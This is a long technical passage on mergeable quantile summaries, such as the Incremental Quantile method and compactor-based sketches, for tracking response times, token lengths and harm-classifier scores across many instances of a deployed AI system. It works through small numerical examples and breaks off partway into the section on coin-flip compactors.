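# Mergeable quantile summaries for monitoring deployed AI systems, and what their tails reveal about rare harmful outputs

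## Quantiles, data streams and what can be measured in a deployed AI system

A quantile is the value below which a given fraction of the data lies. The 0.5 quantile is the median, and the 0.99 quantile is the 99th percentile. Engineers use quantiles to describe the response times of online services, and can also use them to describe an AI system in public use. Such a system runs many copies of a model. Each copy, or *instance*, handles a share of the requests and produces its own streams of numbers, such as the response time and output length for each request, and perhaps a score for how harmful the output looks.

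Moving all those numbers to one place uses network capacity and storage. Instead, each instance can keep a *summary* (also called a *sketch*), a small record from which one can estimate the quantiles of a much larger stream. Summaries are *mergeable* if an operator can combine them in any order and get the same accuracy as a single summary of all the data. Chambers, James and colleagues (2006) described a system of this general design for office email in *Monitoring Networked Applications With Incremental Quantile Estimation*. A small program on each employee's computer kept a fixed-length record of transaction times and sent it to a central server at intervals, say every hour. They called the program a monitoring agent, a term unrelated to AI agents.

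### Ten response times

Suppose one instance answers ten requests, which take 0.8, 0.5, 1.2, 0.4, 12.0, 0.7, 1.9, 0.6, 1.0 and 0.9 seconds, in order of arrival. The *rank* of a time is its position in the sorted list. The *distribution function* F(x) is the fraction of the data at or below x.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response time x (s) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 12.0 |
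| F(x) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The quantile at level q of N values is the value at rank qN, rounded up if qN is not a whole number. The median of the ten times is therefore the fifth, 0.8 seconds, and the 0.9 quantile is the ninth, 1.9 seconds. Textbooks often put the median of ten values halfway between the fifth and the sixth, but the difference rarely matters in large data sets. Equivalently, the quantile at level q is the smallest x for which the distribution function F(x) is at least q. At least a fraction q of the values therefore lies at or below the quantile, rather than strictly below it, which makes a difference when many values tie.

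This reference is mostly about *tail quantiles*, those at levels close to 1, where it is easier to count ranks from the top. The 12-second request has rank 1 from the top and the 1.9-second request has rank 2. Ten values give little information about the tail, because their 0.95, 0.99 and 0.999 quantiles are all 12.0. The 0.999 quantile can differ from the maximum only with at least 1,000 values, and the 0.999999 quantile only with at least a million.

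A *one-pass* method reads each value once, as it arrives, and does not store the whole stream. Some statistics can be computed exactly this way. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2022), which describes Amazon's service for monitoring machine-learning models in production, uses the mean as an example. The summary holds a count and a sum. For each new value, the program adds 1 to the count and the value to the sum (the *update*). If two machines host the same model, the program adds their counts together and their sums together (the *merge*). Dividing the total sum by the total count gives the overall mean (*finalize*). An operator who stores a count and a sum for each hour can also get the mean for any run of hours. The largest value seen so far is just as easy to keep and merge.

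Nigenda and colleagues point out that an exact median is impossible without storing all the observed items. After the first five arrivals in the example (0.8, 0.5, 1.2, 0.4 and 12.0 seconds), any of the five could still be the median of all ten. If the next five requests all take longer than 12 seconds, the median is 12.0. If four of them take less than 0.4 seconds and one takes more, the median is 0.4. A program that discards any of the five values may therefore lose the median, and the same reasoning applies to a stream of a billion. Nigenda and colleagues add that users are almost always content with a value between the 49th and the 51st percentile.

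A quantile summary therefore gives an estimate, and its error can be measured in two ways. The *rank error* is the distance between the rank of the returned value and the requested rank. The *value error* is the distance between the returned value and the true quantile, in the units of the data. In the tail, a small rank error can come with a large value error. If someone asks for the 0.9 quantile of the ten times, an answer of 1.2 seconds is off by one rank and 0.7 seconds, while an answer of 12.0 seconds is also off by one rank but by 10.1 seconds.

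### Why operators watch the tail

The mean of the ten times is 2.0 seconds, longer than nine of the ten requests took. A service that answered every request in exactly 2.0 seconds would have the same mean, but nobody using it would wait 12 seconds. In a long stream, however, a few slow requests barely change the mean. Ten requests of 60 seconds each, among a million that otherwise take 1 second, raise it by about 0.6 milliseconds.

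*Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter in Google's handbook for the engineers who run its services, gives a less extreme example. If a web service has a mean response time of 100 milliseconds, 1% of its requests might easily take 5 seconds each. Those requests contribute 50 milliseconds to the mean, so the other 99% need only average about 50 milliseconds each. An engineer who sees only the mean can't tell that some people waited fifty times as long.

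The chapter also describes a Google team that based its performance target for Bigtable, a storage system, on the mean. The worst 5% of requests were often much slower than the rest and had a large effect on the mean. Alerts fired constantly, and the team spent so long sorting through them that it often missed the problems that affected users. Part of its solution was to switch the target temporarily to the 75th percentile while it repaired the underlying faults. This deliberately ignored the slowest quarter of requests, so a quantile target still requires a decision about which requests to leave out.

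Rare slow responses matter more when one task depends on many servers. In *The Tail at Scale* (2013), Jeffrey Dean and Luiz André Barroso consider a server that usually responds in 10 milliseconds but takes a second or more once in 100 times. If a user's request needs answers from 100 such servers, the probability that all of them are fast is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so 63% of users wait a second or more. Even if only one response in 10,000 is slow, almost one in five users waits that long when each request needs 2,000 servers.

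Delays compound similarly in AI agents, though the steps run in sequence. *TraceLab* (2026), which analyses the traffic of coding agents, found that a full response takes about eight steps on average, each ending in a tool call. If each step independently had a 1% chance of stalling, about 8% of eight-step responses would contain a stall.

The numbers that AI systems produce are also heavily skewed. Models read and write text in tokens, fragments about the size of a short word. The median output in the *TraceLab* data was 252 tokens per step for Claude and 184 for Codex, while the 99th percentile was a few thousand, roughly ten times the median. Inputs vary far more, from roughly 100 to 100,000 tokens in *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026). That range includes different kinds of use. MiniMax-M2.5, whose traffic resembles coding work, took long inputs and returned short outputs, while DeepSeek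 R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, did the opposite.

No bell curve fits a mixture like that, and Chambers and colleagues had the same problem with email transaction times. Their 41,928 measurements, from 15 employees over one month, ranged from 1 millisecond to 233 seconds. The distribution had several peaks, and no standard transformation made it even symmetric. They judged the mean and variance inadequate, though easy to compute, and used the median and tail quantiles instead.

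### Why percentiles cannot be averaged

An operator with many instances wants one figure for the whole fleet, but averaging the instances' 0.99 quantiles can give a badly wrong result.

Suppose instance A serves 9,900 requests at 1 second each, and instance B, which has a fault, serves 100 requests at 21 seconds each. The 0.99 quantile is 1 second for A and 21 seconds for B. The average of these two quantiles is 11 seconds, a time that no request took. The 0.99 quantile of all 10,000 requests is the value at rank 9,900, which is 1 second.

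Weighting the average by traffic does not fix the problem. The weighted figure is 1.2 seconds, which here is just the mean of all the requests. No other formula would work either. Suppose that 99 of A's requests had taken 30 seconds and the other 9,801 still took 1 second. A's own 0.99 quantile is the value at rank 9,801, so it is still 1 second, and B has not changed. But the pooled data now contain 199 slow requests, and the value at rank 9,900 is 21 seconds instead of 1. Both instances send the same quantiles and request counts as before, so no formula that uses only those numbers can distinguish the two cases.

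Distribution functions do combine. The pooled function is the average of the separate ones, weighted by the number of requests:

F(x) = (9,900 · F_A(x) + 100 · F_B(x)) / 10,000

In the original example, F_A(1) = 1 and F_B(1) = 0, so F(1) = 0.99 and the pooled 0.99 quantile is 1 second, the correct value. Chambers and colleagues built their Incremental Quantile method on this kind of averaging. Each instance should therefore send something close to its whole distribution, so that the operator can compute quantiles after merging.

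Prometheus' *Histograms and summaries*, part of the manual for a widely used monitoring program, gives the same advice. It describes averages of precomputed quantiles as "statistically nonsensical" and recommends histograms, which count how many values fall into each of a set of ranges, because a server can simply add the counts. (Confusingly, Prometheus uses the word "summary" for the list of precomputed quantiles, the very thing that does not merge. In this reference a summary is always a record from which one can estimate quantiles.)

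### What an instance can record

Times and lengths are easy to measure. vLLM, a program for serving language models, keeps histograms of the time to the first token, the delay between tokens, the total time per request and the number of tokens in each prompt and output. It also counts finished requests by the reason they finished. None of this requires anyone to judge whether an output was good, but each measurement needs a definition. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a list of standard names for such measurements, measures the time to the first piece of a response from when the client issues the request, so it includes time on the network. A server that starts timing when the request arrives will record a shorter time, so the two measurements should not go into the same summary.

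Token entropy can also be measured directly, but its meaning is less clear. At each step a language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how spread out they are. With natural logarithms, two tokens at 50% each give 0.69, while a split of 99% and 1% gives 0.06. In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) computed entropy from the 20 most likely tokens at each step, whose probabilities many commercial services expose. To test whether it could stand in for a judgement of quality, they trained a small classifier on entropy statistics to predict the scores that a second language model, acting as judge, gave to conversations. For four of nine models, the predictions closely followed the judge's average scores for whole categories of conversation. In a related test on science and mathematics questions, estimates for whole groups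 of answers could be accurate even where the classifier did little better than chance on single answers. This is good enough for finding a weak subject area, but it suggests the method would struggle to catch one bad output in a million. Low quality is also not the same as harm.

An instance can count a refusal directly if a filter outside the model blocks the response. But if the model declines in ordinary prose, the recorded finish reason may be the same as for any other response, and a classifier then has to detect the refusal from the text.

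Deciding whether an output is harmful always requires judgement. A *harm score* is a number that a classifier assigns to an output, with higher scores for outputs it rates as more likely to be harmful. The *harm rate* is the fraction of outputs that are actually harmful. Scores can misrepresent this rate because classifiers make mistakes. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge model that returns one of five values (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1) and counts an output as harmful at 0.75 or above. Another team could reasonably choose a different cut-off. Scores from different judges also do not share a scale. OpenTelemetry warns that a score of 1 could mean "relevant" under one evaluator and "not relevant" under another. Merging therefore makes sense only if every instance uses the same classifier.

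Memoli Buffa and Del Corro point out that the cost of using a language model as a judge grows in proportion to traffic, so in practice most traffic goes unscored. If an operator scores a random 1% of outputs and one output in a million is harmful, the judge will score a harmful one about once in every 100 million requests.

Developers nonetheless try to measure harm rates in live use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared estimates made before release with the actual rates of disallowed content in traffic to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In six of nine categories, estimates from a uniform sample of real traffic were closer to the actual rates than estimates from deliberately difficult prompts.

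### The scale of deployment

By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, about 29,000 a second, according to UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, which reports on research from Harvard, Duke and OpenAI. ChatGPT had some 700 million weekly users then. In July 2026 OpenAI said it had more than 1 billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), so the daily number of messages is probably higher now. Other companies' software also sends requests through OpenAI's programming interfaces, which OpenAI said in 2026 were processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute, or over 21 trillion a day.

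At this scale, rare events happen daily. Angell and colleagues give the example of a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output, so the expected number of harmful outputs is one a day. In a footnote, they treat this number as equal to the probability of at least one harmful output, which is a good approximation only when the expected number is far below 1. Here the probability is about 63%, by the same arithmetic as for the 100 servers, so more than a third of days would have none. At 2.5 billion messages a day, the same rate would produce about 2,500 harmful outputs daily.

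Small tests can miss rare harmful outputs entirely. Angell and colleagues put 313 openly harmful requests to five safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests drew a harmful output. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, 74% of them drew at least one. For Phi-4, the figure rose from 1% to 27%. These were fairly small models facing requests that most users never make, so the percentages are a poor guide to the harm rate in ordinary traffic. They do show that a model can refuse a request once, or many times, and still eventually comply.

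Suppose that 10,000 instances share the 2.5 billion messages equally. Each handles 250,000 a day and, at a harm rate of one in a million, produces a harmful output about once every four days. In one instance's data for a day, the 0.999999 quantile is indistinguishable from the maximum, but the fleet's merged data has 2,500 values above that quantile. If a classifier ranked every harmful output above every harmless one, those 2,500 values would be exactly the scores of the harmful outputs.

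The rest of this reference covers two questions in turn. The first is whether small merged summaries can track a whole fleet's distributions accurately enough to be useful. The second is whether their tails can reveal harmful outputs at rates such as one in a million, given that the summaries discard most of the data and the classifiers make mistakes.

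## How one instance summarises its data and a server merges the records

Chambers and colleagues developed the Incremental Quantile (IQ) method at Bell Labs after engineers in a business unit of its parent company, Lucent Technologies, brought them the monitoring problem. Many copies of the algorithm would run in the background on each office computer, one for every kind of transaction and every quantity measured, so each copy had to read the data only once and use little memory and processor time. The hourly records had to be short and all the same length, and the engineers wanted nearly the same algorithm on the desktops and on the server. Chambers and colleagues explain in *Rejoinder* (2006), their reply to comments on the IQ paper, that the business plan gave accuracy less weight than adding features easily and serving more users, so any gain in accuracy had to be easy to program.

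The operator of a language model may want short records of equal length from thousands of instances, even though a machine that runs the model has far more memory than an office computer of that period. IQ is a simple way to produce these records. It averages distribution functions and converts sets of quantiles into distribution functions and back.

### Two buffers and four steps

Each monitoring agent has two blocks of memory. The data buffer D collects the newest values, up to N of them. The quantile buffer Q holds T, the number of values the agent processed earlier, and M estimated quantiles of those values, Q_1 to Q_M. Each quantile corresponds to a fixed probability level, p_1 to p_M. The lowest level is 0 and the highest is 1, so Q_1 is the smallest value processed so far and Q_M is the largest. When D is full, the agent uses it to update Q, then empties D. Before the first update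 T is 0, so the first set of quantiles comes from D alone.

The update has four steps. The agent does the first three at every value x that appears in Q or D.

1. *Turn Q into a distribution function.* F_Q(x) is 0 below Q_1 and 1 from Q_M upwards. Between two neighbouring quantiles, where Q_m ≤ x < Q_{m+1}, it follows a straight line:

   F_Q(x) = p*_m + (p*_{m+1} − p*_m) · (x − Q_m) / (Q_{m+1} − Q_m)

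   Here p* is the level p after the agent has trimmed it to lie between 0.5/T and 1 − 0.5/T.

2. *Turn D into a distribution function.* F_D⁺(x) is the fraction of the new values at or below x, and F_D⁻(x) is the fraction strictly below x.

3. *Take the weighted average.* The old data have weight T and the new data weight N:

   F^±(x) = (T · F_Q(x) + N · F_D^±(x)) / (T + N)

4. *Invert the average.* For each level p, the agent finds x⁺, the smallest x with F⁺(x) ≥ p, and x⁻, the largest x with F⁻(x) < p. If they are the same value, it is the new quantile. Otherwise the new quantile lies between them:

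   Q_new = ρ · x⁻ + (1 − ρ) · x⁺, where ρ = (F⁺(x⁺) − p) / (F⁺(x⁺) − F⁻(x⁻))

The agent then adds N to T.

The trimming in step 1 affects the two ends of the data. The largest of T values accounts for 1/T of the data. Trimming leaves half of this share at the maximum and spreads the other half over the gap just below it. Chambers and colleagues considered a smooth curve that extended past the maximum, but it would have produced quantiles larger than any value in the agent's data.

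### One update by hand

Suppose an agent has processed ten response times, and Q holds 100, 200 and 400 ms at levels 0, 0.5 and 1. Ten more response times then fill D: 120, 150, 180, 220, 260, 300, 350, 420, 500 and 900 ms. With T = 10, the agent trims the levels to 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95. Since N is also 10, the average weights both buffers equally.

| x (ms) | F_Q(x) | F_D⁺(x) | F⁺(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
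| 100 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 120 | 0.14 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| 150 | 0.275 | 0.2 | 0.2375 |
| 180 | 0.41 | 0.3 | 0.355 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 220 | 0.545 | 0.4 | 0.4725 |
| 260 | 0.635 | 0.5 | 0.5675 |
| 300 | 0.725 | 0.6 | 0.6625 |
| 350 | 0.8375 | 0.7 | 0.7688 |
| 400 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| 420 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 500 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 900 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

F⁻ is 0.05 lower than F⁺ at each of the ten new values and equal to it at the three old ones.

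For the median, the smallest x at which F⁺ reaches 0.5 is 260 ms. The largest x at which F⁻ is still below 0.5 is 220 ms, where it is 0.4225. So

ρ = (0.5675 − 0.5) / (0.5675 − 0.4225) = 0.466

and the new median is 0.466 × 220 + 0.534 × 260, or about 241 ms. At level 1 both searches end at 900 ms, which becomes the new maximum. At level 0 no x has F⁻ below 0, so a program has to treat the minimum separately and keep the smaller of the two minima, 100 ms. If Q also had a level of 0.75, both searches would end at 350 ms and the agent would store exactly that observed value.

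*Method for generating quantiles from data streams*, a patent on the method granted to Chambers and colleagues in 2004, describes a simpler version. The agent does not trim the levels, and the new quantile is the smallest x at which the averaged function reaches p. For these twenty values that gives a median of 240 ms, so the choice of version hardly matters in the middle of the data.

The information the agent discards matters more. Q now holds 100, 241 and 900 ms, with T = 20. Before the agent emptied D, the averaged function put 95% of the values at or below 500 ms. At the next update, the agent will draw a straight line from 241 to 900 ms, which puts only 69% of the values at or below 500 ms. One slow response has stretched the whole upper half of the stored distribution, so the estimated share of responses slower than 500 ms rises from 5% to 31% without any new data.

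### Logit spacing and logit interpolation

Storing more quantiles shortens the gaps between them, so the straight lines drawn across those gaps cause less error. A larger D also reduces the error, because each batch then captures the data in finer detail. If memory is limited, the designer can still choose which quantile levels to store. Placing more of them near one level improves the estimates there but worsens them elsewhere.

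Chambers and colleagues either spaced the levels evenly between 0 and 1 or spaced them evenly on the *logit* scale. The logit of p is

g(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

with the natural logarithm. It is 0 at the median, 2.2 at level 0.9, 4.6 at 0.99 and 6.9 at 0.999. Each extra nine adds about 2.3, so evenly spaced logits put about as many levels between 0.99 and 0.999 as between 0.9 and 0.99.

For one of their tests, Chambers and colleagues used the minimum, the maximum and 98 levels between 0.0025 and 0.9975, spaced evenly on the logit scale. Of the 98, 31 lie above 0.9 and 12 above 0.99. If they had spaced 100 levels evenly from 0 to 1, nine would lie between 0.9 and the maximum, and none between 0.99 and the maximum. *Computing Extremely Accurate Quantiles Using t-Digests* (2019) uses the same scale to keep the clusters of a later summary small near both ends of the data.

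Logit *interpolation* is a separate choice. It changes the curve that the agent draws between two stored quantiles. The agent converts the two levels p_0 and p_1 to logits, draws a straight line between those, and converts the result back into a level:

F_Q(x) = g⁻¹( g(p_0) + (g(p_1) − g(p_0)) · (x − x_0) / (x_1 − x_0) )

where x_0 and x_1 are the stored quantiles on either side of x, and g⁻¹(y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−y)). Step 4 changes in the same way, with logits in place of the levels in the formula for ρ. Trimming is essential here, because the logit of 1 is infinite while the logit of 1 − 0.5/T is not.

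In the journal article, Chambers and colleagues left the minus sign out of the inverse logit, printing it as 1 / (1 + exp(x)). Code that uses this formula turns the logit of 0.99 into 0.01. The patent includes the minus sign. It also applies the logit only above the median and leaves the lower half linear, which is reasonable for response times because their long tail is on the right.

Chambers and colleagues suggest taking logarithms of the data first as another remedy for a long right tail. The two remedies can be combined. The table shows what each would do with the three numbers stored in the worked example, where the averaged function put 95% of the values at or below 500 ms.

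| Interpolation between 241 and 900 ms | Estimated share at or below 500 ms |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 69% |
| Straight line, log times | 76% |
| Logit | 81% |
| Logit, log times | 88% |

Both remedies help, but three stored quantiles are too few for any of these curves to recover what the agent threw away.

Ideally the transformation would turn the distribution function into a straight line, but the agent does not know the distribution. Chambers and colleagues expect logit interpolation to be more accurate than linear interpolation when the tail is exponential. In an exponential distribution with mean m, the fraction of values above x is exp(−x/m), so the logit of F(x) is x/m + log(1 − exp(−x/m)). For large x the second term is close to zero, so the logit is nearly the straight line x/m.

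This case is common in AI systems. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed billions of requests to models on Alibaba's cloud service and found that exponential distributions fit the output lengths of ordinary language models very well, with one obvious exception, a small general-purpose model. Suppose a model's output lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 200 tokens, and Q holds the exact 0.99 and 0.999 quantiles, 921 and 1,382 tokens. The true 0.995 quantile is 1,060 tokens. Linear interpolation between the stored quantiles gives 1,177, which is 11% too high, while logit interpolation gives 1,060. Response times may behave similarly, since *A Year in LLM Serving* found that the median time to complete a request rises in proportion to output length.

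Input lengths have heavier tails. Xiang and colleagues fitted a mixture of log-normal and Pareto distributions to the input lengths of general-purpose models. In a Pareto tail, the fraction of values above x is a power of x, so the logarithms of the values have an exponential tail. It therefore makes sense to take logarithms of input lengths before using logit interpolation. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are harder to handle. The lengths of those steps had two peaks in Alibaba's data, and no single transformation will straighten a distribution with a gap in the middle. An operator would need to store more quantiles there or keep separate summaries for the two kinds of response.

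### How the server merges the records

An agent sends the server a record containing the number of values it has processed, T_a, and a fixed selection of the quantiles in Q, always including the minimum and the maximum. In the tests on email data, Q held 100 quantiles and the record held 11, at levels 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9, 0.95, 0.99, 0.999 and 1. The agent doesn't send the other quantiles, but keeping them makes the reported ones more accurate. If the agent has processed fewer values than the record can hold, it sends the values themselves.

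At 8 bytes a number, a count and 11 quantiles take 96 bytes. In the previous section's example, each of the 10,000 instances answers 250,000 messages a day, which produces about 10,400 response times an hour. Sending them all would take about 83 kilobytes, almost 900 times as much.

The server has its own D and Q, but its D fills up with records instead of single values. For each record that contains quantiles, it computes a distribution function F_a by the same interpolation as in step 1, with the record's quantiles in place of Q. It pools the raw values from the other records, N in total, into F_D. Then it averages everything:

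F^±(x) = (T · F_Q(x) + N · F_D^±(x) + Σ T_a · F_a(x)) / (T + N + Σ T_a)

The sums include only the records that contain quantiles. The server inverts this average as an agent does in step 4, stores the new quantiles in Q and empties D for the next batch of records.

The averaging is exact, as it was for instances A and B in the previous section. But a time such as 500 ms will usually fall between two of a record's 11 quantiles, so each record's figure for that time is an interpolated estimate. The merged figure is only as accurate as those estimates.

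The server's output has the same form as its input, plus a count of the agent records that went into it, so the server can merge its own output again. In the email tests, it combined the users' hourly records into an hourly record for the whole group, then combined those into daily records. Nobody has to fix the groupings in advance. An administrator who suspects a problem with one office's network can merge the records from that office alone. The operator of an AI system could do the same for one data centre or model version, provided that each record is labelled with its source.

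The drawback is that every stage adds another round of interpolation. The order in which records arrive could also affect the result, because the server reduces each batch to a fixed number of quantiles before it reads the next. In one simulation the order made no visible difference, but Chambers and colleagues did not prove that it never does. IQ records are therefore easy to combine, but they are not mergeable in the strict sense used in this reference, because IQ has no accuracy guarantee even before merging.

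### Two tests on email data

Chambers and colleagues tested the method on the 41,928 email transaction times described earlier. In one test, a single agent read the whole month's data as one stream, with room for 100 values in D and 100 quantiles in Q. It used the logit-spaced levels up to 0.9975 and interpolated linearly on the logarithms of the times. They compared its estimates with the true quantiles, found by sorting all the data.

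| Level | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQ estimate (ms) | 190 | 323 | 821 | 1,338 | 4,674 | 5,154 |
| True quantile (ms) | 189 | 320 | 826 | 1,280 | 4,807 | 5,147 |
| Two standard errors (ms) | 1.3 | 5.4 | 32 | 72 | 134 | 130 |

The estimate of the 0.99 quantile was 133 ms too low, an error of 2.8%. The largest relative error was at the 0.95 quantile, where the estimate was 4.5% too high. These are good results after 420 updates, each of which replaced the agent's entire record of the data with 100 numbers.

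The last row gives the standard error, which measures how much a true quantile would vary by chance if someone drew another 41,928 values from the same distribution. All six errors are within two standard errors, though the one at level 0.99 only barely. The calculation treats the transactions as independent, but Yu (2006), in *Comment*, finds it hard to imagine a computer system in which they would be. When a server slows down, many transactions in a row are slow. Yu would have liked IQ to report a measure of uncertainty with each estimate, but thought it might be harder to compute in real time than the quantile itself.

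The comparison also stops at level 0.995. About 105 of the 41,928 times lie above the 0.9975 quantile, and Q keeps only the largest of them.

The test of merging used a different set-up, with evenly spaced levels in Q and the 11 quantiles listed above in each record. The agents and the server again used straight lines on log times. After merging across the 15 users, 92.9% of the 768 hourly estimates of the 0.9 quantile were within 10% of the true value, as were 99.9% of the hourly medians. Chambers and colleagues attribute the larger errors in the 0.9 quantile to the shortness of the records. After the further merge into days, the 0.9 quantile was within 10% on all 32 days and the median on 31.

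This is weaker evidence for a large fleet than it looks. The data average about 55 transactions an hour for the whole group and fewer than four per user. Even if nearly all the email fell in working hours, a typical record covered perhaps 15 or 20 transactions. Under the method's rule, many users' records would have contained the raw values, with no loss. An AI instance's hourly record might summarise 10,000 values. The merging results also cover only the median and the 0.9 quantile, not the tail. Neither email test used logit interpolation, which Chambers and colleagues tried on simulated data.

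In the abstract of their conference talk, *Computation and Aggregation of Quantiles from Data Streams*, they report that IQ outperformed the algorithm previously in use, but that using so little computing power greatly increased error in simulations.

### What the authors conceded

Chambers and colleagues call IQ "quick and dirty". They did not fully understand its *bias*, meaning its consistent error in one direction, or whether its estimates converge on the true quantiles as data accumulate. There is good reason to doubt that the estimates converge, because a longer stream reduces chance variation but adds no stored quantiles, so the error from drawing the wrong curve between them remains. In their simulations, bias in the tails did not shrink as the stream grew.

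A summary can interpolate and still have a proven limit on its rank error. *SplineSketch* (Łukasiewicz, Tětek and Veselý, 2025) describes a mergeable summary of this kind, which also stores points on the distribution function and joins them with cubic curves that never decrease. To guarantee the limit, its algorithm moves the points as data arrive, splitting ranges that have become too full and combining others.

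IQ also doesn't account for change over time. An agent that never restarts gives every value equal weight, however old. After a million values, a new batch of 100 counts for 0.01% of the average, so a sudden slowdown would barely move the median for a long time. Sorting D also discards the order of the values within a batch. Yu notes that the method implicitly assumes a stable distribution, and Lawrence, Michailidis and Nair, in their *Comment* (2006), add that estimating a quantile well is a different task from detecting a change in it.

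The number and length of AI requests change over time. In *A Year in LLM Serving*, requests peaked on weekday afternoons and evenings, Universal Time, and fell overnight and at weekends. Xiang and colleagues compared three periods of the same day and found that the average input length differed by a factor of up to 1.63 and the average output length by up to 1.46. For one mid-sized model, inputs were 13% longer in the afternoon than at midnight, but outputs were 18% shorter. A merged record for the day would mix these periods, so nobody could tell from it whether most of the slow responses came in one busy hour.

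Chambers and colleagues suggest exponential weighting, in which each new batch gets a fixed share of the average, say 5%, so that older data gradually fade. They also suggest starting each reporting period with a Q suited to that time of day. Yu proposes a moving window, which drops the oldest block of data whenever a new one arrives. This gives a clean cut-off, but the agent has to keep all the raw data in the window so that it can subtract them later, which a summary is largely meant to avoid. For an operator who already collects hourly records, the easiest course is to start each hour afresh and keep the hourly records after merging them.

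Another weakness is data with *spikes*, values that occur many times. If 5% of network packets have exactly the same size, sorting the data will usually give that size for any quantile within the spike. IQ may give a different size, because it draws sloping lines where the true distribution function jumps. When a spike covers several stored levels, IQ preserves most of the jump but blurs its edges.

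Spikes are common in AI systems. A model stops generating when it reaches its maximum output length, so long answers can pile up at exactly that number of tokens. The judge that Angell and colleagues used gives only five different harm scores, so every score falls on a spike. If the stored 0.98 quantile is 0 and the stored 0.99 quantile is 0.25, linear interpolation gives 0.125 for the 0.985 quantile, a score that the judge never gives. Chambers and colleagues recommend counting the values at known spikes separately and passing only the rest to IQ. For this judge, five counters would record the whole distribution exactly, leaving no values to pass to IQ.

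IQ keeps the levels in Q fixed, even when they are badly placed. An algorithm that adjusted them would be more accurate but slower and more complicated. Chambers and colleagues suggest collecting some data beforehand to learn the rough shape of the distribution and choosing the levels to match. In *Class IQAgent*, a version of the method in the Java library Smile, users have a simpler choice to make, the batch size. The default is 1,000 values, and the manual suggests 10,000 for streams of more than a million.

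For extreme tails, Chambers and colleagues suggest moving the outermost levels outwards as the stream grows, so that after T values the lowest level above 0 is about 0.5/T and the highest level below 1 is about 1 − 0.5/T. For an instance with 250,000 values, the highest level below 1 would be about 0.999998.

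## Summaries that guarantee the rank of the value they return

The Incremental Quantile method sets no limit on how wrong its estimates can be. Computer scientists who study data streams have mostly fixed a limit on the rank error and looked for the smallest summary that stays within it. The summaries in this section work only by comparing values, and they return values that occurred in the data. Taking logarithms first therefore doesn't change which observation they return, and if a judge scores every output 0 or 0.25, they will never return an estimate of 0.125.

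### What full mergeability requires

Let n be the number of values and ε the rank error an operator will accept, as a fraction of n. If ε is 0.1% and n is a million, the returned value may be up to 1,000 ranks away from the requested rank.

*Mergeable Summaries*, by Agarwal, Cormode and colleagues, uses S(D, ε) for any summary of the data set D that stays within this limit. Let s(n, ε) be the largest size that such a summary can have for n values. The method is mergeable if some algorithm can combine any S(D₁, ε) and S(D₂, ε) into an S(D₁ ⊎ D₂, ε), where D₁ ⊎ D₂ is the pooled data with repeated values kept. The result must have the same ε as the inputs, and its size must be at most s(n₁ + n₂, ε).

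The word "any" makes this requirement strict because the inputs may themselves come from earlier merges, so the limit has to hold after any number of merges in any order. Later papers call this *full mergeability*. If the method is randomized, the result must still be valid with at least a fixed probability, however many merges came before. Adding a single value is the same as merging with a summary of that value, so every fully mergeable summary can also be built in one pass over the data.

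Many earlier methods lost some accuracy at each merge. An operator could compensate by starting with a smaller ε, but only if they knew in advance how many rounds of merging there would be.

The Greenwald–Khanna summary, published in 2001, uses no random numbers, so its error limit always holds. The number of values it stores grows as O((1/ε) log(εn)), where O leaves out constant factors. Cormode and Veselý proved in 2020 that no deterministic method that only compares values can grow more slowly. But the known algorithm for merging two Greenwald–Khanna summaries can double the error, from ε to 2ε. Agarwal and colleagues could neither prove nor disprove that the summary is fully mergeable.

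They did prove a weaker property, *one-way mergeability*. A central summary can absorb any number of others, provided that none of those was produced by a merge. The server reads an approximate distribution from each incoming summary and inserts it into the central one as if it were new data. The total error is at most the central summary's ε plus the largest ε among the others, so the operator can set each ε to half the desired limit. This would suit a server that collects records directly from 10,000 instances, but not an operator who merges within each data centre and then merges the results.

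Agarwal and colleagues conjecture that the Greenwald–Khanna summary is not fully mergeable, and that any fully mergeable deterministic summary that only compares values must grow in proportion to the data. An older deterministic method by Manku, Rajagopalan and Lindsay merges and stays small, but it works only if the total amount of data is known in advance, which the definition of full mergeability rules out. Agarwal and colleagues therefore used random numbers.

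### Halving a buffer by coin flip

Their method and its successors rest on the *compactor*, a buffer that halves its contents whenever it fills up:

1. Sort the values in the buffer.
2. Flip a coin to decide whether to keep the values in the odd positions or those in the even positions, and discard the rest.
3. Double the weight of each kept value, which now stands for twice as many of the original data.
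4. Pass the kept values up to the compactor on the next level, and empty the buffer.

To estimate the rank of x, a program adds up the weights of all stored values at or below x.

Suppose a buffer with room for eight values holds the first eight response times from the opening example: 0.8, 0.5, 1.2, 0.4, 12.0, 0.7, 1.9 and 0.6 seconds. If the coin flip selects the odd positions in sorted order, the compactor keeps 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.9. Otherwise it keeps 0.5, 0.7, 1.2 and 12.0. Either way, four values remain with a weight of 2 each, so the total weight is still 8.

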